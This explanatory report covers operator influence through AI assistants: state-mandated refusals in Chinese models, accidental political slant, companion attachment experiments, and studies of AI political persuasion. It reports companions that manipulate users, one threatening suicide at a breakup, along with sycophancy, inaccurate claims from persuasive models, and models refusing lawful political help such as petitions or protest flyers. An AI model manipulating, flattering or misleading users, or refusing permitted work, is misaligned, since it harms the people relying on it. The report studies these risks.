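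An operator can also prevent an assistant from answering. It can use post-training to teach the model to refuse, or run a separate filter that reads each question and answer and blocks some of them. A few people could maintain such a filter. Ball and Hackemann report that Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Users are much more likely to notice a refusal than an important argument missing from an otherwise good answer.

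The app can influence what people ask about. Five weeks into the experiment by Velez and colleagues, only a third of the participants with the persuasive assistant had had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. The researchers then put an economics story into the app's daily news digest and added suggested topics to its home page. Three weeks later the share was 60%. At the earlier pace, reaching 60% would have taken 11 more weeks. A small product team could do the same in a commercial app, and the suggestions would look ordinary to users. A later section discusses whether such conversations change people's views.

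### What governments require

China has the most detailed rules on what AI models may say. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity or harms the country's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. The regulator also reportedly requires their providers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model must decline to answer. Ball and Hackemann say about half of these concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

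Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Another described Chinese internet regulation without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

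*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Chinese models are simply more cautious about everything. It uses requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table gives the share of English-language requests that four Chinese and four American models refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
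|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi offered a plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city but would not help with the same petition in China. General caution cannot explain such large gaps between otherwise identical requests. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to help organize people, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused most requests to organize people even when the purpose was to support the government. This resembles the priorities of China's human censors, who often tolerate criticism but suppress anything that might lead people to act together.

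When Liu and colleagues made the requests in Chinese, the gap between China and other countries was much smaller. But the models evaded the request without openly refusing in 23% of their answers, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would therefore underestimate the restrictions.

Neither study proves that the rules caused the refusals, but two findings point toward regulation. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between Chinese and foreign models on less sensitive questions, and ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, dated from before the rules took effect. Liu and colleagues write that companies may make their models refuse too much because they are unsure what the regulator will punish, but also that safety training may have spread to political topics or that the training data may already reflect censorship.

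The United States government has used softer means than China's. The Trump administration has used executive orders and federal purchasing power to push developers away from what it calls "woke" ideology, according to Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections*. A US company can refuse a federal contract and still offer its model to the public, whereas a Chinese company needs approval before it can launch. But a developer that sells one model to everyone might change it for everyone to keep the government as a customer. Ball and Hackemann think the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship outright and might also protect an owner who slants a model by choice.

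Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran are among the states that have reportedly intervened in AI models or tried to develop their own in line with the government's agenda. Strict rules in a large market could affect users elsewhere, because a company may find it cheaper to apply them worldwide than to maintain a separate model for each country.

### The censor's toolkit

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann argue that the field is unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit", because its methods work equally well whatever the intentions are. To teach a model not to explain bomb-making, a developer collects a set of forbidden requests and rewards the model for refusing them and helping with the rest. The procedure is the same whatever the set contains, so replacing the questions about bombs with questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square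 massacre would train the model to withhold information about the massacre. The Chinese regulator's list of questions to decline is one such set of forbidden requests.

Alignment methods can help a government censor, even though it can also ban foreign models, as China has done, or block keywords. People who have no assistant may look for a foreign one. They have less reason to if a domestic assistant helps with homework and recipes and is silent only about the Party.

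Dissent is also much harder to separate from ordinary questions than bomb-making is, because so many ordinary questions involve politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. Yet when three of those models were asked only to classify such requests, they correctly labeled 95% of them as harmless in this respect. Censorship with current methods makes a model less useful, which gives companies a reason to limit the censorship.

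Better alignment methods would reduce these side effects, and Ball and Hackemann's argument is strongest on this point. If Grok had followed Musk's wishes exactly, it would have moved right on every issue he cared about without praising Hitler, and far fewer people would have noticed the change. The same methods can also restrain the powerful. Anthropic trained Claude to refuse some requests even from the government, which was part of its dispute with the Pentagon. But a developer can later remove such restraints with further training.

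Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, since models without safeguards have already harmed people. They also call for competing models and for ways to check what values a developer has given its model. Both proposals are sensible because the danger depends on who chooses *D* and whether anyone else can see it.

### Deliberate and accidental slant

Many assistants have a political slant that nobody seems to have chosen. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in popular models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for neutrality. In a Washington Post test, Grok leaned further right than the other assistants but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, which the social network Gab markets as conservative and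 Christian, also frequently gave left-leaning answers, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. If companies that want a conservative assistant cannot reliably produce one, an assistant's slant is weak evidence of what its maker intended.

Censorship can also spread to models whose developers never agreed to it. Waight and colleagues asked commercial American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, probably because the Chinese text available for training includes a lot of state media. The researchers found more than three million documents from such media in one open training dataset, although these were only a small share of its Chinese text. They ran these tests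 in 2023 and 2024, but a co-author later reported on the website solomonmg that newer models reproduce phrases from state media even more often.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found a similar pattern in refusals. Ten models refused 34% of requests for material criticizing the authorities in five countries that restrict such speech, compared with 14% for five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers about Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. According to DCN, Nicolas Suzor, who wrote about the results for the Board, stresses that they do not show the cause, which might be biased data or safety measures that interact badly. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid the problem.

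Outsiders usually see only a model's answers, and an order from the chief executive can produce the same answers as careless data collection. On October 21, 2026, the research group Convovo asked two models to name a candidate in each of 479 American elections. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when the models picked a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat about 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican about 92% of the time. The researchers used the interface for software developers, and the ordinary chat apps refused the same question. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates, Grok refused every time in 441 of the 479 races. Grok's earlier choices may have depended on the pages it found, but Convovo changed two things at once, so the cause is unclear.

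Some evidence is more useful than other evidence for judging intent. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a slant is deliberate, given evidence *E*, are the earlier odds times *P*(*E* | deliberate) / *P*(*E* | accidental). Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%). If a test would find slanted answers 90% of the time when a company steers on purpose and 60% of the time when it does not, a positive result raises the probability only to 27%. Suppose instead that the answers change the day after the owner complains about them, and that this would happen in 50% of deliberate cases but only 2% of accidental ones. The probability then rises from 20% to 86%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Musk's public promise to fix an answer is stronger evidence of intent than a large survey of Grok's opinions.

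Outsiders would need the company's own records to detect steering that an owner wanted to hide. They would need to see who changed the prompt, what instructions the graders received and why the company excluded certain data. Even those records might not show every form of steering, since a company that discovers an accidental slant it likes can decide not to correct it, without needing an engineer.

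## Why might companion AI give its operator more influence?

Companion AI is any AI system that someone uses for an ongoing personal relationship, as a friend, partner or confidant. Companies sell Replika and Character.AI for this purpose, but people also form such relationships with general-purpose assistants. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a companion by the role it plays for the user, not by what its designer intended. By this definition, ChatGPT is a companion for some of its users.

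An operator can slant a companion with the same methods it could use on any assistant, but those methods may influence users more when used on a companion. A tenant might ask an assistant about the rent cap once, but complain to a companion about the landlord every evening. The companion's operator then has many more chances to influence what the tenant thinks of the rent cap, and the tenant probably trusts the companion more than the assistant.

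### From friendship to influence

The AI researcher Beth Barnes made this argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), crediting many of the ideas to Carl Shulman. The argument starts from the claim that ordinary persuasion achieves little. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have very small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Barnes also found only small measured effects from propaganda, for instance one or two percentage points of the vote. Barnes suggests that evolution made people hard to manipulate. Our ancestors often stood to gain by manipulating one another, so people who were easily fooled would have done badly, and few simple tricks should still work when a stranger tries them.

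Unlike strangers, friends and partners already have a person's trust and can return to a subject for years. Barnes thinks they probably affect people's views much more than existing persuasion campaigns do.

Until recently, nobody could have the influence of a close friend over millions of people, because one person can only be close to a few others. Companion AI removes that limit. If ten million people each talked to a companion for 20 minutes a day, they would spend about 3.3 million hours in conversation daily. A political party would need about 417,000 staff working eight hours a day to match this. Those staff would also have their own opinions, whereas a single operator controls the instructions and post-training behind every copy of the companion.

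Barnes points out that a companion can influence a user without permanently convincing them in one conversation, as long as the user trusts it and comes back before the effect wears off. Suppose each conversation moves a user's view by *δ* points and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. After many conversations, the total shift approaches *δ* + *δr* + *δr*² + …, which equals *δ*/(1 − *r*). If *δ* is 0.5 and 90% of the shift survives each day, a daily user's view eventually moves about 5 points. For a weekly user, only 0.9⁷, or 48%, survives between conversations, so the total approaches just under 1 point. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that every conversation moves the user's view by the same amount.

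The claim about friends and partners has the weakest evidence, and Barnes concedes that data on it are hard to get. Couples often share political views, but people tend to choose partners who agree with them, so we cannot tell from the similarity how much they influence each other. Some of a partner's influence may also come from things a companion AI lacks, such as a shared household and a stake in the same decisions.

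Knox and colleagues describe a less direct effect. If more of the social influence on a person comes from AI systems, a smaller share comes from other people. A tenant who spends evenings with an AI companion may not hear the arguments that friends might have made for the other side of the rent-cap question. Knox and colleagues present their causal claims as hypotheses for others to test.

### Barnes's forecasts five years later

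Barnes defined two products that would count as "moderately competent persuasion", one of which is the "companion bot", an AI persona tailored to one person, who can talk to it as much as they like. After some months, there is about a 50% chance that the person has formed an emotional bond with it and wants to continue. The bot then affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and someone else can fully control which opinions it conveys.

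The "assistant bot" wins trust by giving useful, correct answers on everyday matters that the user can check. There is about a 50% chance that the user then starts to prefer its advice to that of human friends on matters the user cannot check. The user lets it filter much of their information, for example by reading its news summaries, and becomes locked in to the product.

Barnes gave each product a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, given about $100 million of effort on top of general progress in AI. Barnes expected that once AI could plan like that, AI systems seeking power for themselves would matter more than persuasion. Barnes called the estimates "very made-up numbers". They also don't cover whether companies would sell such products by 2026, although Barnes saw reasons to think the technology could arrive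 in five to ten years.

Much of what Barnes described is now on sale. Users of companion apps can choose a persona, a face and a voice, and many assistants remember earlier conversations. The assistant bot has probably come closer to Barnes's definition than the companion bot. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that 42% used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 13% for news, so relatively few people let an assistant filter their news. Users also aren't firmly locked in, since ChatGPT has lost considerable market share to Gemini.

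Nobody has tested whether a companion bot affects its user's opinions as much as a human partner does. Operators also lack full control over the opinions a model conveys, as xAI's trouble with Grok showed.

### Amodei's prediction

Amodei makes a much stronger claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he lists AI propaganda among the ways AI could strengthen autocracies. He thinks that much more powerful models, which knew people's daily lives and could influence them over months or years, would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". As evidence that today's models already have a powerful psychological influence, he cites "AI girlfriends" and "AI psychosis" (a popular name for delusions that some people develop during long conversations with chatbots).

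He is writing about future AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and he does not say that companion apps can brainwash anyone now. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He runs one of these companies himself, and he warns that they could "use their AI products to brainwash their massive consumer user base".

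His evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Falling in love with a chatbot is a large psychological change, but many of the people who do so were looking for company, whereas users never asked to adopt an ideology that the operator picked. Barnes noticed a similar problem with brain damage and drugs, which can make people believe bizarre things with complete conviction, although inducing one specific belief seems much harder. Barnes thought that beliefs about whom to trust might be an exception, and that exception would be enough for an operator that wanted users to trust its companion on politics.

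### How many people have a companion

Surveys differ widely on how many people use AI for companionship, mostly because they ask different questions. Before a trial that began in April 2025, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults whether they had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) uses a broad definition that covers emotional and social uses. Gallup asked more than 16,000 young people around the world whether they had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Pew and the advocacy group Common Sense Media each surveyed American teenagers. Silberling describes the Pew survey in *About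 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026), and Knox and colleagues cite the Common Sense Media survey.

| Source | Group | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, 2025 | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
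| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Elon University, September 2026 | US adults who use the internet | Emotional or social use, broadly defined | 27% |
| Gallup (Slashdot), November 2026 | Young people worldwide | Having an AI companion | 33% |
| Pew (Silberling), February 2026 | US teenagers | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media (Knox and colleagues), 2025 | US teenagers | Using AI companions at least a few times a month | 52% |

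Some of these surveys would count someone who once asked ChatGPT for advice after an argument, and others would not. The lower figures are the better guide to influence, because the case for operator influence depends on regular use. In the British survey, only 8% used AI in this way weekly and 4% daily. Pew's 4% for companionship would still be roughly ten million American adults.

Users are also younger than average. One in five Americans under 30 gets emotional support or advice from chatbots, twice the share among all adults, according to Pew Research Center. Most companion use happens on large general assistants. In the British survey, 68% of those who had sought company or support from AI used a product such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used one designed for companionship. So the companies with the largest audiences are also the main operators of companions.

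These surveys measure how often people use AI, not how long they use it. Pew Research Center reports that about 24% of American adults use a chatbot daily and 4% "almost constantly", but this includes work and web searches. Without reliable figures for the hours people spend with AI companions, the comparison with a friend or partner remains rough.

### Experiments on attachment

Kirk and colleagues tested whether an AI system that tries to build a relationship makes people more attached to it. They adjusted the behaviour of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a steering vector. Each layer of the model represents text as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers trained a second list, *v*, to capture relationship-seeking behaviour such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience, then replaced *h* with *h* + *λv* at one layer. The multiplier *λ* controls the direction and strength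 of the change. At +1 the model is very warm and personal, at 0 it behaves normally, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

Nearly 2,000 people talked to one of five versions of an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version, whether the conversations were about personal matters or British policy debates, and whether the model could remember earlier sessions. By the end, people who used the relationship-seeking versions rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.83 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who used the relationship-avoiding versions (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46). In a separate trial with a single session, there was no clear difference a month later.

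The effect was strongest at *λ* = 0.5. At full strength the model seems to have put people off, perhaps because they did not want a machine to claim a life of its own. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had been increasing. The median 2025 model matched *λ* = 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already approaching the most effective level.

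People's enjoyment faded as their attachment grew. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. They also reported more sadness each week when the conversations ended, and this sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less. This would suit an operator that needs people to keep returning. Participants also felt comfortable telling every version personal things (68 out of 100 on average), which would help an operator learn what matters to each user.

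Participants could tell whether the model remembered them, but memory did not make it more appealing or improve their wellbeing. A month may be too short for shared history to matter, but the result is evidence against the idea that a companion's influence over people comes mainly from the information it has about them.

A smaller trial suggests that most people do not get hooked. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. In a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% of respondents in the Replika group had kept using it, while 62% in the other group had kept playing the games.

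The two trials are compatible because Kirk and colleagues compared warm and cold versions of an AI system, while Guingrich and Graziano compared a companion with something else people enjoy. Both assigned companions to people who had not sought one out. In the Replika trial, participants who most wanted company at the start were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a larger impact on their social lives. If this pattern holds more widely, an operator's influence would be concentrated in a minority of users, and averages across all participants would understate its influence on them. The same trial found no sign that psychologically vulnerable people were more affected, but it was too small to rule this out.

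Some AI companions discourage people from leaving. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed users into longer conversations, claimed to need their care and pushed for more intense relationships. When one user suggested breaking up, the companion threatened suicide. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online forums and public posts, so their study cannot show how common this is. The chat histories do show that commercial products produce such messages, and an operator with political aims would benefit from the same hold on users.

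### When operators change or withdraw a companion

A 2023 change to the companion app Replika showed how much users can depend on an operator's decisions. In February, Luka, the company behind Replika, removed most erotic role-play from the app. Users wrote that their partners had become cold or seemed like different people, and the moderators of a large Replika forum posted suicide-prevention resources. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

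OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users found especially warm. When the company replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users described the loss as a bereavement, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It permanently withdrew the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, despite renewed protests. By then, according to OpenAI, only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, though that is hundreds of thousands of people given the size of ChatGPT's audience.

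Knox and colleagues call this weakness "vulnerability to product sunsetting". The users could not keep a copy of the companion because they did not have the weights. Their attachment also makes them less willing to switch, so an operator can raise the price further before they leave.

But both companies backed down at first because users immediately noticed that the personality had changed. People who talk to a companion every day may spot a clumsy change sooner than people who occasionally ask an assistant questions, but they could still miss a gradual political slant.

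Users may also adapt to a new companion faster than the protests suggest. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 companion users talk to an unfamiliar generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants began to see it much as they saw their own companions. If people can move to a new companion this easily, a rival could win them over, and the operator would have less influence over them. These participants had not lost their own companions, though, so the study provides little evidence about how people cope when an operator takes one away.

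### Attachment and political obedience

Affection doesn't always change people's politics, since someone can love a partner for decades and still vote for a different party. Some direct evidence also suggests that warmth alone does not persuade. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment in which 407 people dealt with a fictional everyday problem while an AI assistant argued against the experts' recommendation. The researchers varied how warm the assistant was and whether it tailored its arguments to the user. The neutral, untailored version persuaded people most. But the participants had no relationship with the assistant, and friendliness from a stranger may seem like a sales technique. The experiment is therefore better evidence about assistants with a warm tone than about companions people have known for a year.

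A companion that is good at forming bonds with users may be bad at changing their minds. When Kirk and colleagues raised *λ* from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's score on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, rose from 37% to 89%. An operator that wants users to become attached to its companion therefore tends to get one that tells them they are right. The operator could still use it to encourage users who already support its side, or to influence users on subjects where they have no opinion yet. To persuade committed opponents, the companion would have to give up some of the agreeableness that attached them to it.

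Users may also leave a companion that pushes views on them. In the eight-week field experiment described earlier, Velez and colleagues found that people with the persuasive assistant rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Someone with a strong bond to a companion would probably tolerate more persuasion before leaving, because they would lose a relationship as well as a tool. The operator of a companion could therefore push views harder than the operator of an ordinary assistant before losing users, but nobody has measured how much harder.

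Many people also benefit from companions. Knox and colleagues, who wrote mainly about harms, accept that companions might improve users' wellbeing and their relationships with other people, and they note that simple voice agents already help some autistic adolescents and people with limited mobility. Most young users don't seem to be replacing their friends, since about 93% of the people in Gallup's survey had at least one strong in-person friendship. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood only slightly after each conversation and brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health after a month. Even large benefits would not remove the political danger, because a companion can comfort someone and still mislead them about a rent cap. However, a ban on companions would deprive people of the benefits.

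### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured whether a companion that people have used for months can change their political views. Ordinary chatbots can persuade people in a single conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found conversations 41–52% more persuasive than static messages, but the participants had no relationship with the AI. Velez and colleagues ran a longer experiment that provides some evidence about repeated contact, but they used a general assistant rather than a companion.

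Kirk and colleagues came closest to a design that could test whether relationship-seeking AI persuades people more than cold AI. In half of their trial, participants discussed British policy proposals with an AI that always argued in favour, and they recorded their support before and after each conversation. The main results cover attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, but not these changes in opinion. Analysing the changes could show whether the relationship-seeking versions were more persuasive, and whether any difference grew over four weeks.

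A proper test would start with people who already have a companion and randomly give some of them a version with a political slant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d*, researchers would need about 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*²/*d*² people per group, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 2,450 people per group. University researchers would find it hard to recruit that many established companion users, and an ethics board might object to interfering with relationships that matter to the users. A large operator could run the same experiment as an ordinary product test and would not have to publish the result.

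## How far can one AI conversation move people?

Researchers know much more about the effects of single conversations with an AI than about those of long relationships with one. The main experiments had more than 100,000 participants in total, and in most of these studies an AI argued for one side of a political question for about ten minutes. The experiments therefore measure what an operator could achieve in favourable conditions, such as when a tenant listens to the whole case against rent caps.

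### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, reports the largest set of experiments. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, recruited 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two to ten rounds of messages with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 positions. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

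An effect of 10 points here means that participants ended up an average of 10 points closer to the AI's position than the control group, not that one in ten of them changed sides. The best-known commercial models in the study moved people by about 9 to 12 points.

The researchers found that a model's size affected its persuasiveness less than many people had feared. Across all the models, multiplying the computing power used in training by *k* added about 1.59 × log₁₀(*k*) points, so a hundredfold increase would add 3.2. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. By the same formula, a developer would need about 160 times the computing power to get that gain from size alone.

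The team also post-trained models to persuade. Training a model to imitate earlier successful conversations had no clear effect. It worked better to train a separate "reward model" to predict how far each reply would move the listener. The main model wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the researchers sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that two open-weight models achieved without it, a gain of about a third. The largest gain from post-training was 51%. Commercial models gained much less from the reward model, perhaps because their 12 replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

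Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. This is some evidence against the idea that an operator's stored notes about users give it special power over them. But the researchers gave the models only a short statement of each person's views and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that a tenant has used for two years has far more information about that tenant.

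A model using the best combination of all these methods would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, and people who disagreed at the start by an estimated 26.1 points.

### Voters and candidates

People may be less willing to change their preferred candidate than their opinion on a policy. Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested this in a paper that *Nature* published at the same time. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans placed themselves on a 100-point scale between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the two. The model was given the participant's preference and told to be respectful and factual. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

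The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters less, by 1.51 points according to Waldron, or 2.3 according to Czarnek in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. About a third of the overall effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's (2025) commentary on both papers, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The models won over opponents more than they strengthened existing support, and they persuaded more people when they discussed policy rather than the candidates' personalities.

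The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points before the 2025 national elections. The biggest shift was in Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. A plausible explanation is that Americans had spent years forming an opinion of Trump, but few had thought much about psychedelics. This fits another of the team's findings, that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. If that explanation is right, an operator could sway people more on a local question such as the rent cap than in a presidential race.

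### Debaters, canvassers and advertisements

Most political advertisements hardly change anyone's mind, so an AI could outperform them without being very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people, including elite debaters. British participants chatted by text about one of ten policies without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

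| Human persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. The debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but still trailed the AI by about 4 points.

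In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared the leading developers' models with one another and with real campaign advertisements. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered a $15 federal minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. They counted how many people took the AI's side afterwards, so their percentages are not comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale. On tuition, a conversation raised support by 20.3 percentage points and an advertisement by 13.5. On the minimum wage, a conversation raised it by 13.6 points and an advertisement by 5.9, although the advertisement figure comes from an earlier experiment, adjusted to match the new participants. The advertisements lasted no more than a minute and the median conversation had seven turns, so advertisements may achieve more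 per minute of a voter's attention.

In the second experiment, from November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). Claude's lead over Grok on the minimum wage is too large to be chance, but the other gaps are less certain. The models almost never refused to argue for the side they were assigned.

These effects fade. In the *Science* experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had disappeared. An operator that wanted to influence an election this way would need to hold the conversations in the last few weeks before the vote, or repeat them. None of these studies tested whether the effects of repeated conversations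 add up.

### Many claims, delivered quickly

The leading explanation for why AI persuades so well is information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. In the *Science* experiments, the researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. This difference is the 27% gain from prompting. Telling a model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the versions tested.

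The contest with the debaters tested this more directly. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. This made it 4.2 points less persuasive, and it only tied with the coached debaters. That is less than 0.2 points for each claim removed, so extra claims probably add less once there are many of them.

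It isn't clear why the number of claims matters. A longer list is more likely to include the one argument that works on the listener, but people may also take its length as a sign that the case is strong.

Chen and colleagues found evidence against this explanation. They used the same instruction to provide facts, and overall it made no difference. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Across 4,790 conversations, how far people moved was unrelated to the use of named sources and numbers, but strongly correlated with suggestions of something to do, such as calling a representative. That correlation may not be causal, because a model might suggest a phone call mainly to people who already seem to be changing their minds.

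They also question a test in which Lin's team forbade their models to use facts. The effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. But a model that cannot mention facts may be worse at conversation in general, which would make the drop weaker evidence about the role of facts than it appears. The test that limited the AI's speed has a similar weakness, because participants also enjoyed the slower conversations less and felt less understood.

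Several kinds of experiment still suggest that information density explains a large part of how persuasive an AI conversation is. But telling a model to use more facts does not reliably make it more persuasive, perhaps because some newer models already use as many as a listener can take in.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive models in the *Science* experiments were also less accurate. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, says this is because a model that has to keep producing facts will eventually run out of true ones. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its accuracy dropped from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of methods produced 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which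 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the team told a Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade more people. In the contest with the debaters, participants were also hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims was false (a correlation of 0.05).

Lin's team found that their models made errors even when told to stick to facts. In all three countries, the models that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. An operator could therefore misinform one party's supporters more than the other's without intending to.

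In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. An instruction to say only accurate things greatly weakened their ability to promote the theories, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every time. Honest operators can therefore use such an instruction as a simple safeguard against spreading falsehoods.

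A dishonest operator can leave the safeguard out. On many questions the operator would not need to lie, because it can choose which real studies the assistant mentions.

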